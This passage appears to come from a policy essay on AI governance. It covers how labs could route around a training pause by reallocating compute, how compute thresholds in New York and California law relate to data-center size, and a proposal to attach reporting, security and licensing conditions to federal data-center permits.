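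Labs can also move computing they already have. OpenAI split its computing evenly between answering users and research in 2025, so cutting the first by a fifth would have raised the second by a fifth. Better methods also let labs do more with the same computing. At the pace Goldstein and Salib report, the cost of reaching a given performance would fall by almost two thirds during a one-year pause. A pause might slow that progress somewhat, because researchers need computing to test new methods.

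A developer just under New York's limit could still produce a model that the California law counts as frontier. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 50-megawatt data center holds about 21,000 recent chips. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would pass California's threshold in about eight weeks. The biggest labs probably train on several times that many chips.

A large data center is harder to hide than software because it takes years to plan and needs a grid connection. That makes a permit a practical place to attach conditions, as the ICC could with its railroad certificates. A federal permit could require the owner to report how many chips it installs, verify who rents them, meet security standards that protect model weights from theft, and notify the government before a customer starts a very large training run. If the customer had no license for that run, the owner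 would have to refuse.

These duties would have to cover existing data centers too. If they applied only to new ones, labs would do their riskiest training in the old ones, and the hyperscalers that own most of them would gain an advantage over newcomers.
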